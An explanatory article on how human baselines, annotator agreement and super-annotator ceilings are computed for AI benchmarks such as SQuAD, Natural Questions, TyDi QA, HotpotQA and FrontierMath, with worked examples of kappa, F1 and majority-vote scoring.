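# How human and super-annotator scores are used to judge whether a benchmark is solved

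## Benchmarks, answer keys and human scores

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be sentences to classify, questions to answer or pictures to describe, and the result is usually a single number. Papers that introduce a benchmark often also report a human baseline, which is the score that people get on the same items. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found one in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks that pair images with questions. Researchers treat a benchmark as an open problem while the best system scores well below the human baseline, and many call it solved once a system matches that score.

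In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add a social condition to the definition. They count a dataset and a metric as a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps that condition and widens the rest of the definition to cover tests in which people interact with the system. The condition matters here because calling a benchmark "solved" signals to that community that it should put its effort elsewhere.

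### From annotators' answers to an answer key

A program can mark a test only if someone has first written down the right answers. The list of right answers is called the answer key, and researchers also call its entries gold labels. In language and image datasets, the answers usually come from annotators, people who label or answer each item, often for a small payment per item.

The cheapest way to make an answer key is to have one person label each item. A more reliable way is to have several people label it and use the majority's answer. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) uses both methods in one dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair is definitely true given the first (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). About nine-tenths of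 the pairs have only the label that the writer of the second sentence intended. For the rest, including the whole test set, four more workers labelled each pair, and any label that at least three of the five people chose went into the key. In one pair, the first sentence describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the second describes two men laughing at cats on the floor. Four people chose neutral and one chose entailment, so the pair is labelled neutral in the key.

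All five people agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. For roughly 40%, at least one person chose a different label from the one in the answer key. For the other 2%, no label got three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments.

A third method accepts several answers to the same item, which suits questions that people can answer correctly in different words. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a reading test in which each answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. They collected at least three answers to every question in the development and test sets, and a system is scored against the accepted answer it matches best.

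### Scoring rules

Accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right, is enough when every item has one label from a short list. It can mislead when one label is rare, since a system that never predicts that label can still score high. For free text, the strictest rule is exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to one in the key.

Other tasks have no fixed number of answers. If the task is to mark every noun phrase in a sentence, a system can go wrong by marking too much or too little, and two figures capture this. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 combines them:

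F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues apply the same formula to the words of a single answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a reader answers "monsoon trough". Both words are in the key, so precision is 2/2, or 1. The key has four words without "the", and the answer includes two of them, so recall is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, while the exact match score is 0.

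The scoring rule affects human scores as well as machine scores. On the SQuAD test set, the same human answers score 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to inessential words, such as "movement of the", and few to real disagreement about the answer.

### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. The simplest version is a percentage, but annotators who guess will also agree some of the time. Carletta calculated how often in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996). Two people who choose at random between two equally common labels agree on half of the items. If both guess one particular label 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of the items by chance.

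Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, Pₑ:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators sort 100 product reviews into positive and negative:

| | Second annotator: positive | Second annotator: negative |
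|---|---|---|
| First annotator: positive | 40 | 10 |
| First annotator: negative | 5 | 45 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 reviews, so Pₒ is 0.85. The first annotator chose "positive" 50 times and the second 45 times. By chance, both would choose "positive" on 0.50 × 0.45 of the reviews and "negative" on 0.50 × 0.55, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. If most of the reviews were positive and the four cells, read row by row, held 80, 10, 5 and 5, raw agreement would still be 85%, but Pₑ would rise to 0.78 and kappa would fall to about 0.32.

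Researchers decide by convention how much agreement is enough. Carletta cites a rule from content analysis that a value above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that no such thresholds are universally accepted. The sentence-pair dataset has a kappa, in a version for more than two annotators, of 0.70 overall and 0.60 for the neutral label. The overall kappa allows only tentative conclusions under the rule Carletta cites, yet Bowman and colleagues call the overall rate of agreement extremely high. They also think the kappa figures probably underestimate agreement, because the pool of annotators was large and uneven.

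James describes a common shortcut for measuring agreement between annotators who mark stretches of text, which is to compute F1 with one person's marks as the key and another's as a system's output. The same calculation can produce a human score. Rajpurkar and colleagues got their 86.8% by taking the second answer to each question as the human attempt and the remaining answers as the key. A published "human performance" figure is thus often a measure of agreement between annotators.

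### Why dataset authors report a human score

One purpose of human scores is to show that a task can be done. A low machine score on a test that people also fail may only mean that the questions are unclear. To build *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) looked for tasks beyond the systems of the day but within reach of most college-educated English speakers. They tried each shortlisted task on people and on a standard model, then threw out those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. The gap between human and machine scores on the finished benchmark is therefore partly a result of this selection.

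Authors also want to show the gap between model and human scores. Researchers call this gap headroom and treat it as the amount of progress a benchmark can still measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their model's F1 score of 51.0% with the human score of 86.8% and concluded that their dataset was a good challenge for future research. Within months, other researchers had reached 70.3%, closing more than half of the gap.

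Researchers also use human scores to decide when to stop using a benchmark. To learn whether significant headroom remained on GLUE, an earlier suite of nine English tasks, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance in *Human vs. Muppet*. Their estimate was 87.1, when the best model on 24 May 2019 stood at 83.9. By early July a newer model had scored 88.4. Wang and colleagues took this as grounds for replacing GLUE, writing that it was no longer a suitable measure of progress towards its goals, even though substantial room for improvement towards those goals remained.

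### Where the habit came from

The first benchmarks did not include human scores. Raji and colleagues trace benchmarking to the computer trade of the 1960s, where buyers ran standard programs on several machines to decide which to purchase. In the 1980s, speech recognition and machine translation researchers funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work from public training data and a referee scores their entries. This arrangement ranks competitors well but does not show how good the winner is.

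In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) studied programs that decide which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, for instance whether "crane" is a bird or a machine. Published systems got about 70% on the word "interest", but nobody could tell whether that was good, so they estimated a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they imagined a program that ignores the context and always picks the word's most common sense, which would be right 75% of the time on ambiguous words. For the ceiling, they assumed that nobody can measure a program more finely than human judges agree with one another.

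Gale and colleagues first tried a ceiling from an experiment by the psychologist Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences by the sense of a common noun and agreed only 68% of the time. This ceiling was below the floor, which left no room to show that one program was better than another. To get what they called "dynamic range", a forerunner of headroom, they changed the task. Five judges, including the three authors, looked at 82 pairs of encyclopedia lines and decided only whether a word had the same sense in both. On average, a judge agreed with the majority 96.8% of the time.

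Each judge's own vote counted towards the majority, so with five judges and two possible answers that average could never have fallen below 60%. Carletta later objected to another study on similar grounds. As Gale and colleagues acknowledged, the ceiling was also measured on a much easier task than the one the programs performed. Their remark on part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on, holds up better. The floor for tagging was about 90%, the ceiling was about 95%, and most programs were already at or near the ceiling. They suggested refining the experiment so that it would again show differences between good programs, and did not declare tagging solved.

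Human scores entered the government-run competitions at about the same time. Beth Sundheim supplied the first estimates for the 1992 Message Understanding Conference, a contest in extracting structured facts from news text. Will (1993), in *Comparing Human and Machine Performance for Natural Language Information Extraction*, measured four experienced government analysts under more controlled conditions. Their error rate on articles about microelectronics was 33%, which Will found more surprising than the best machine's rate of about 62%.

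Will also had to ask "who decides what the correct answer is?", because the analysts who took the test also wrote the answer keys. For each article, one analyst wrote the key after consulting his or her own first attempt and a colleague's. In a longer paper under the same title, Will (1993) compared first attempts with the finished keys. The error was 15.5% for the analyst who wrote the key, 27% for the colleague whose attempt the key-writer consulted, and 37.4% for analysts who had no part in it. Equally skilled analysts could therefore have error rates that differed by more than a factor of two, depending on how much they had influenced the key. To compare analysts with machines, Will used only keys that the analyst being tested had not influenced.

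By 2001 researchers were using a person's score against an existing key as a bound. In *Rule Writing or Annotation* (2001), Ngai and Yarowsky studied the marking of simple noun phrases, where an annotator must see, for example, that "New York Friday" is two phrases. The key was the Penn Treebank, a large collection of text that linguists had annotated by hand. Seven computer science students without formal training in linguistics practised for about 15 minutes, marked 500 sentences as training material for a program, and then marked 100 test sentences. Their F-measures (F1 scores) on the test set ranged from 83.86 to 92.92.

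Ngai and Yarowsky called these figures an effective upper bound, but only for systems *trained on those annotators' data*. Programs trained on the Treebank itself had already scored 92.0 to 92.8 in published results, higher than most of the seven students scored on their smaller sample. Whether human agreement limits a model at all is a separate dispute, which later users of such figures often did not address.

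Ngai and Yarowsky scored their students one at a time. For their GLUE score of 87.1, Nangia and Bowman instead took the majority vote of five workers on each item in most of the tasks and marked that vote. A single-annotator score is what one typical annotator gets when marked against the answers of others. A super-annotator is an artificial test-taker whose answer to each item researchers compute from many annotators' answers. The two scores can differ widely on the same items, as they do on Natural Questions, a 2019 question-answering benchmark whose paper reports both.

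## What a single annotator's score measures

Researchers can get a single-annotator score without giving anyone a separate test. They take the answers that annotators have already supplied for the answer key, hold one back from each question, and mark it as if a system had produced it. A clear account of the method comes from d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues (2020), in *FQuAD*, a French reading test modelled on SQuAD. They collected three answers to each question in the development and test sets, then proceeded as follows:

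1. Treat the first answer to each question as the prediction and the other two as the key.
2. Score the prediction against each answer in the key and keep the better score.
3. Average these scores over all the questions.
4. Repeat with the second answer as the prediction, then with the third, and average the three results.

For a question with k answers, where s(a, b) is the exact match or F1 score of answer a marked against answer b, the human score is:

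score = (1 ÷ k) × Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of s(aᵢ, aⱼ)

d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues mention a question about Napoleon to which "May 1804", "in May 1804" and "1804" are all acceptable answers. If those were the three answers on file, the method would give these scores:

| Answer held out | Closest of the other two | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1804 | in May 1804 | 0 | 0.80 |
| in May 1804 | May 1804 | 0 | 0.80 |
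| 1804 | May 1804 | 0 | 0.67 |

All three people are right, yet the human score on this question is 0% by exact match and about 76% by F1.

The "single annotator" is often several people. In SQuAD, each crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) answered questions about one article at a time, so the held-out answers can come from many people.

### Why SQuAD has several human scores

In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues held out only the second answer, rather than each answer in turn, so their figure depends on which answer came second. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, listed a higher human score for the older SQuAD test.

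Two other groups had new people answer SQuAD's development questions. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted to compare *NewsQA*, their reading test on CNN articles, fairly with SQuAD. They gave 1,000 SQuAD questions to the four English speakers who had taken the NewsQA test, and scored the answers against one group of the crowdworkers' responses. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, doubted that the crowdworkers were a convincing baseline, because the crowdworkers did not know how much detail SQuAD answers usually include and got no feedback. They therefore took the test themselves, after each participant had answered 500 practice questions and compared the results with the key.

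| Reported by | SQuAD questions | Who answered | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2016 | Version 1.0, test | Crowdworkers | 77.0 | 86.8 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2016 | Version 1.0, development | Crowdworkers | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018 | Version 1.1, test | Crowdworkers | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues | Version 1.1, development | Crowdworkers | 80.5 | 91 |
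| Trischler and colleagues | 1,000 from development | Four English speakers | 65.0 | 80.7 |
| Miller and colleagues | About 1,000 from development | The researchers, after practice | not given | 95.1 |

The human score on the test set rose by 5.3 points of exact match and 4.4 points of F1 between the two papers, and neither paper explains why. The only documented difference is that the 2016 figures are for version 1.0 of the dataset and the 2018 figures are for version 1.1. Version 1.1 does not seem to have been easier in general, since Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that one neural model did about equally well on both versions, and the human score on the development set barely changed. A change in the stored answers to the test questions would fit this pattern, but neither paper confirms one.

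Whether a model outscores humans can depend on which human figure is used. The best model that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang listed for SQuAD 1.1 scored 78.6% exact match, above the first human figure and below the second. On the development questions, the human scores vary more widely, from 80.7 to 95.1 F1. Trischler and colleagues compared their 80.7 with the best published single model of the time, which scored 77.8. That model was 2.9 points behind people by their measurement and 12.7 points behind by the 2016 measurement.

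Some of this spread may reflect real differences between the people tested, who ranged from crowdworkers to postdoctoral researchers. But Miller and colleagues probably learned mainly what a SQuAD answer looks like from 500 practice questions, rather than how to read better.

The human score for SQuAD 2.0 comes from a majority vote rather than a single annotator. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang hired new crowdworkers, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, and scored the majority answer. They broke ties by preferring an answer over calling the question unanswerable, and shorter answers over longer ones. The result was 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1 on the test set. They added that the SQuAD 1.1 figure probably underestimates human performance because it scores one answer at a time.

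The human F1 of 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 describes single answers, while the 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0 describes a vote, so the drop does not mean that people found the new test slightly harder. The questions also differ, since 4,332 of the 8,862 in the new test set have no answer in the passage. On those, exact match and F1 both give full credit for declining to answer and none for anything else, which helps explain why the two scores are only 2.6 points apart on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 8.9 on SQuAD 1.1.

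Readers have often mistaken these figures for exam results. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* wrongly described the SQuAD score as coming from a group of people who read Wikipedia articles and answered multiple-choice questions. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, was more accurate when it wrote that the score does not measure how well people can do on the test. But it overstated the point by adding that the score is there to reveal badly defined questions, since Rajpurkar and colleagues had collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance".

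### Too few accepted answers

An answer key with few accepted answers penalises people who answer correctly in different words. Human F1 is 91.2% on the test sets of both the French reading test and its English counterpart, SQuAD 1.1, but exact match is 75.9% in French and 82.3% in English. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the length of French answers, which average 4.24 words against 2.72 in English and so are harder to match word for word. They also argue that SQuAD accepts more answers per question, 4.8 against their three, which gives each person more chances of a match. The reasoning is sound, but 4.8 seems to be the number of new answers per question that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang collected for SQuAD 2.0, so it may not explain a score on SQuAD 1.1.

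Holding out an answer also leaves fewer reference answers for scoring people than for scoring systems. If a question has three answers, researchers score a person against the other two and a system against all three. The imbalance is larger in *ASQA* (2022), a test of long answers to ambiguous questions. Its human score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, compares one annotator's answer with one other, while systems get two reference answers.

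Human scores can be several points lower than a system's because people have one fewer answer to match. Suppose a question has two equally good wordings, 80% of people use the first, and only an exact match counts. If the key contains two other people's answers, someone who uses the common wording matches at least one of them 96% of the time, and someone who uses the rarer wording does so 36% of the time, so the average human score is 84%. A system that chose its wordings exactly as people do, but had three answers to match, would score 89%.

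Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) acknowledged the problem in the name they gave their estimate of human performance on *TyDi QA*, a benchmark covering 11 languages. Given a question and a Wikipedia article, a system must pick out the passage that answers the question and then the shortest stretch of text that does so, called the minimal answer, or reply that the article has no answer. Three people annotated each development and test question. To estimate human performance, Clark and colleagues scored one held-out annotation against the other two, and repeated this over all such combinations by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing many random samples from the data and scoring each one. The human F1, averaged over the ten languages other than English, was 79.9 for passages and 70.1 for minimal answers.

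Clark and colleagues called a single annotator's score a "lesser estimate of human performance", because it falls whenever annotators disagree, even if several answers are correct. Some of their questions have more than one acceptable answer. "What is sugar made from?" could be answered with a chemical formula or the names of plants, and one yes/no question could be answered either way. The researchers would have preferred a much larger pool of annotators, but could not afford one in 11 languages.

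The dataset's own quality check suggests how low the estimate is. Trained linguists judged the annotations on 200 questions in Finnish and Russian and found 93% of the minimal answers correct. Yet the single-annotator F1 for minimal answers was only 65.3 in Finnish and 76.0 in Russian. Real mistakes explain part of the difference, since the linguists also found that 15% of the "no answer" verdicts were wrong. But if two annotators overlook an answer that the third finds, the third gets no credit, so these mistakes can lower the score of the annotator who was right.

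### Annotators who helped to write the key

An annotator's score is inflated when the answer key includes that annotator's own votes. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (Farkas and Szarvas, 2008) used radiology reports to which three annotators had assigned billing codes, with the majority's choice as the key. On the test set, the first annotator had an F1 of 75.8 against the second and 67.3 against the third, but 84.6 against the key. The other two also scored higher against the key than against their fellow annotators. Averaged over all three, the human score was about 72 against one another and about 86 against the key.

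Farkas and Szarvas explained that the annotators had influenced the answer key. When the key is a majority vote of three annotators, each annotator matches it whenever at least one of the other two agrees with them. If three people label yes/no items by tossing coins, any two will agree half of the time, but each will agree with the majority 75% of the time. Gale and colleagues' 1992 ceiling had the same flaw.

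The annotators were also at a disadvantage because they never saw the majority's labels, whereas a system trained on those labels can learn the patterns in them directly. Farkas and Szarvas proposed testing a fourth annotator, who could study examples of the key but would have no vote in it. Holding out one of the existing three would also avoid scoring an annotator against a key that includes their own votes, but the remaining two would have no majority when they disagreed.

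Annotators can also raise the human score by determining which questions are kept. *ReCoRD* (2018), a commonsense reading test, kept only development and test questions that two workers had answered correctly, then scored a further worker's answers. That worker earned 91.7 F1 on the test set. The score shows that people can answer the questions that remain, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do on an unfiltered set.

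### Matching the key's style

A human score can depend more on conventions than on skill. In *Identifying Reference Spans* (2017), people and a system had to find the passage of a scientific paper that a later paper was citing. One person scored 5.7 F1, far below the system's best of 17.2. After an adjustment for how titles were handled, the same person's score rose to 21.5, above the system's. The comparison covered only three documents, so it is weak evidence about who does the task better, but it shows how much one convention can change a score.

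Scores based on word overlap tend to be higher for whoever has seen more of the style of the reference texts, which is usually the system. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the words and phrases in a text also occur in a reference text. *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024) applies it to questions that people and models wrote for SQuAD passages. New questions by human annotators were valid but scored only 12.78 out of 100 against the original SQuAD questions. BART-base, a fairly small model, beat the annotators by almost 7%, but it had trained on SQuAD questions, which the annotators had not seen. On NACo, another measure, the annotators' questions scored 74.0 and the originals 75.1, which suggests that the low BLEU score reflected wording more than quality.

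A single annotator's score therefore measures how typical the person's answers are as much as how competent the person is. In the example of the two wordings, a system that always chose the common one would score 99% against three accepted answers, although its answers would be no better than anyone else's. The medical codes show the same effect in real data. Farkas and Szarvas's best system agreed with the individual annotators more than they agreed with one another, with an average F1 of about 80 compared with about 72.

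Clark and colleagues distinguish two purposes a human score could serve. In "a fair contest", the answer key would list every correct answer, and people would lose points only for being wrong. In "a game with preferred answers", the aim is to give the answer most users would want, so the best strategy is to predict the most popular one. The game is meant to reward typical answers, which would be a flaw in the contest. Benchmark papers that report a held-out score as "human performance" encourage readers to interpret it as the result of a fair contest, even when the key contains only a few people's preferred answers.

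Researchers still decide whose judgement counts by how closely it matches other people's. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared pairs of AI-written answers to provide a reference for testing automatic judges. One of them agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, while those five agreed with each other at a rate of 0.56, and the researchers left that person out. The agreement rates alone cannot show whether that person was careless or was careful but had unusual views.

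## How a super-annotator ceiling is built

Building a super-annotator requires many people's answers to the same items. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions. They used these annotations to compute a score for a single annotator and a much higher one for a super-annotator, and they proposed the higher score as the ceiling for their benchmark.

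### The task and its annotators

The questions are queries of eight or more words that several people typed into Google within a short period. Each comes with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. An annotator works through three steps:

1. Decide whether the query is a good question, meaning one that asks for a fact and that an entity or an explanation could answer.
2. Mark the long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item with enough information to answer the question fully. If the page has none, mark "no answer".
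3. Mark the short answer inside the long one. This can be one or more names, dates or similar items, or a plain yes or no. If nothing short will do, mark "no short answer".

About 50 annotators did this work, averaging 80 seconds per question. They found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short answer for 36%, so deciding whether to answer is a large part of the task.

Careful annotators can differ widely on a single question. When 25 annotators looked for a short answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", 14 marked all or part of "to the lungs". Six of them chose the whole phrase, four chose "the lungs" and four chose "lungs". Another six annotators preferred more precise wording about valves and arteries, and the other five decided the page had no adequate short answer.

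Annotators agree more on long answers than on short ones. The most popular choice for each question accounts for 83% of all long answers and 64% of short answers.

### Scoring against five people

Every development and test question has five reference annotations, which together serve as the answer key. If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, a system must match one of their answers. Otherwise, it must decline to answer.

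| Five reference annotations | Response that earns credit |
|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, B | A or B |
| A, B, none, none, none | A or B |
| A, none, none, none, none | No answer |

In the last row, A may be a good answer, but a system that gives it gets no credit. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose two as the minimum partly because of a check by four experts on 139 long answers. The experts accepted 114 of the 122 answers in cases where at least 40% of the 25 annotators had found a long answer, and rejected more than a third of the rest.

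The main metric is F1, with recall computed only over the questions that require an answer. Correctly declining to answer therefore doesn't directly raise a system's score, but it avoids lowering its precision.

### Twenty votes and a cut-off

For each of the 302 questions, the super-annotator's score comes from the following procedure:

1. Set aside five of the 25 annotations as the answer key.
2. Count how many of the other 20 annotators gave an answer.
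3. If fewer than eight did, give no answer.
4. Otherwise, give the answer that the largest number of the 20 chose.
5. Score this response against the five annotations in the key.

None of the 20 voters contributed to the answer key, so the procedure avoids the inflation that Farkas and Szarvas found in their medical codes.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
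| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

The super-annotator's F1 is 13.8 points higher than a single annotator's on long answers and 18.2 points higher on short ones. In both cases recall rises more than precision, because single annotators often decline to answer a question that two of the answer key's annotators answered.

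The scores understate how well the single annotators did the task. Experts judged 90% of their long answers and 84% of their short answers correct, including some that a reasonable person could debate, but the scoring rule credited only 80.4% of the long answers and 63.4% of the short ones. Much of the super-annotator's advantage on short answers probably comes from choosing a wording that other people also chose.

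Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the super-annotator's figures "an effective upper bound" on what a trained model can score. On the dataset's website, Google rounds them to 87% and 76%, labels them a "human upper bound" and says that "matching human performance" will take significant progress. A reader could easily conclude that people score 87%, but a typical annotator scores 73.4%.

The ceiling is also imprecise because it was estimated from 302 questions, while the test set has 7,842. If about half of the 302 require an answer, the recall of 84.6% has a standard error of about three points, so a model that scores a point or two lower is not clearly below the ceiling.

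### Why the vote scores higher

Suppose that 60% of all annotators would give answer A to a question and the other 40% would give none. A system that always answers A earns credit whenever at least two of the five people in the key gave A:

1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.913

An annotator picked at random gives A 60% of the time and declines 40% of the time. Declining earns credit only when at most one person in the key answered, which has a probability of 0.087. The annotator's expected score is therefore:

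0.6 × 0.913 + 0.4 × 0.087 = 0.583

The 33-point gap arises because the super-annotator always chooses the response that is much more likely to earn credit. Both responses may be reasonable, so the gap can exist without anyone making a mistake.

The same calculation gives the point at which answering becomes the better choice. Let q be the share of annotators who would give A, and suppose that everyone else would give no answer. Declining earns credit with probability

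(1 − q)⁵ + 5q(1 − q)⁴

and answering A earns credit in every other case. The two choices are equally good when this expression equals 0.5, which happens at q ≈ 0.314. A system that wants the highest accuracy should therefore answer even when two-thirds of annotators would decline, because the rule asks for only two answers in five.

| Share of annotators who give A | Score for answering A | Score for declining | Score of a random annotator |
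|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.263 | 0.737 | 0.642 |
| 40% | 0.663 | 0.337 | 0.467 |
| 60% | 0.913 | 0.087 | 0.583 |
| 80% | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.796 |

The threshold for answering is higher when the annotators who answer choose different passages. If 32% of annotators answer and all of them choose passage A, answering A scores 0.51 and declining scores 0.49. If half of those who answer choose passage B instead, answering A scores 0.41, so declining is better.

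Statisticians call a policy Bayes-optimal if it makes the best choice on every question, given the true shares. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use this policy to argue that a model can outscore a single annotator even if it learned only from single annotations. Each of the 307,373 training questions has one person's answer, but across many similar questions a model can learn how likely people are to answer and what they tend to choose. It can then give the response most likely to get credit, whereas a person would give their own opinion.

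The super-annotator only approximates this policy, since 20 votes are a noisy estimate of what all annotators would do. When the true share is 40%, only 58% of random samples of 20 annotators would include at least eight who answer. The super-annotator would then score about 0.53 on average, compared with 0.66 for a system that knew the true share. The cut-off of eight looks a little high. If seven of the 20 annotators answer and all choose the same passage, the estimated share is 0.35, above the threshold of 0.314. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not explain why they chose eight, although it is the same proportion as two in five.

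### Four figures called "human"

When several people take the same test, researchers can summarise their results in at least four ways, all of which have been called "human performance". The table gives each figure for five people who are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently.

| Figure | How researchers compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | Take the mean of the individual scores | 0.80 |
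| Majority vote | Score the answer that most members give | 0.942 |
| Best member | Take the highest individual score | About 0.85 on a 100-question test |
| Solved by anyone | Count the questions that at least one member gets right | 0.9997 |

The majority is right when three, four or five members are right, so its score is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.942. The group fails to solve a question only when all five members are wrong, with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

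The best member scored 0.85 by luck. All five are equally able, but their scores on a 100-question test will vary by several points, and the highest will usually be above 0.80. The effect is larger with fewer questions. To find out whether the top scorer really is better than the others, researchers would have to test that person again on new questions.

A group can take a majority vote without knowing the correct answers. The union score, also called "solved by anyone", counts a question as solved if at least one member got it right. It shows that people can solve the questions, but a test-taker given the group's answers could not get that score without knowing which member was right on each question.

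Voting can also make a group's score worse. If each of the five people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, while the union, which counts an item as correct if at least one person is right, scores 92%. On a hard benchmark, the choice between a vote and a union can therefore matter more than the choice of people.

The human scores for SQuAD 1.1 and TyDi QA are closest to what an average annotator would score, while those for SQuAD 2.0 and most GLUE tasks are based on majority votes. The Natural Questions super-annotator is also a kind of vote, with an added rule for declining to answer.

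### When people make the same mistakes

The large gains in the table depend on independent mistakes. In practice, some questions are harder than others and people tend to fail on the same ones. Each group below has five members who are right 80% of the time on average:

| How the mistakes fall | Average | Majority | Solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on equally hard questions | 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.9997 |
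| Everyone gets half the questions right, and each person gets 60% of the rest | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.995 |
| Nobody can do a tenth of the questions, and each person gets 89% of the rest | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Everyone fails on the same questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

To work out a group's ceiling, researchers need to know its average score and how far its members' mistakes overlap. They can measure that overlap only if several people answer the same questions.

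A mathematics contest shows how strong the overlap can be. FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields Medalists. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI invited about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to attempt 23 problems. They worked in eight teams of four or five, with 4.5 hours and internet access. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and that about 35% were solved by at least one team. If the teams had failed independently on equally hard problems, the combined score would have been 81%.

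OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved 22%, which was above the average team and below the combined score. Epoch AI questioned both comparisons. The average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do, because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, and the combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. Epoch AI concluded that the human score on the contest problems was probably between 20% and 30%.

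Even the average is a group score, because the members of each team worked together. A typical participant working alone would probably have solved fewer problems. The best team solved 26% and the weakest 13%, a difference of only three problems, which could easily be due to luck.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate the human score on the whole benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems than the contest. After reweighting the results by difficulty, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment put o4-mini-medium at about 37%, but it had scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubted the adjustment, but still considered 30–50% the most informative range.

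Repeated attempts by one model also solve many of the same problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 35% in at least one of two runs. If the runs had been independent and the problems equally hard, two runs would have reached 50%. After 32 runs the combined score was still only 46%, and doubling the runs from 16 to 32 had added just 1.5 points.

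### HotpotQA's best case

A ceiling can also come from choosing the most favourable comparison on each question. *HotpotQA* (2018) tests systems on questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. A system must answer the question and mark the sentences that support the answer.

To measure human performance, the researchers took 1,000 questions and had at least three new crowdworkers answer each one. They first scored the original worker's response by the held-out method, with the new responses as the answer key. For their "upper bound", they scored each worker's response against all the others and kept the highest score for each question.

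| | Original worker | "Upper bound" |
|---|---|---|
| F1, answer only | 91.40 | 98.77 |
| F1, answer and supporting sentences | 82.55 | 96.37 |
| Exact match, answer and supporting sentences | 52.30 | 84.60 |

A question gets full marks if at least two of its four workers respond identically. An exact match of 84.60 therefore means that on 84.6% of the questions, at least two workers marked exactly the same answer and sentences. This is useful evidence of agreement, which is how the researchers interpreted it, but it does not show that any system could score 84.60.

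Kwiatkowski and colleagues raised this objection in their own paper. They argued that the references the method selects are unrepresentative of those in HotpotQA's evaluation set, and that it is unclear whether anyone could reach the resulting bound. A simple case supports them. Suppose that workers always choose between two equally popular sets of supporting sentences. Among any four workers, at least two must agree, so the upper bound is 100%. But HotpotQA scores systems against a key written by one worker, which a system would match at most half the time on average.

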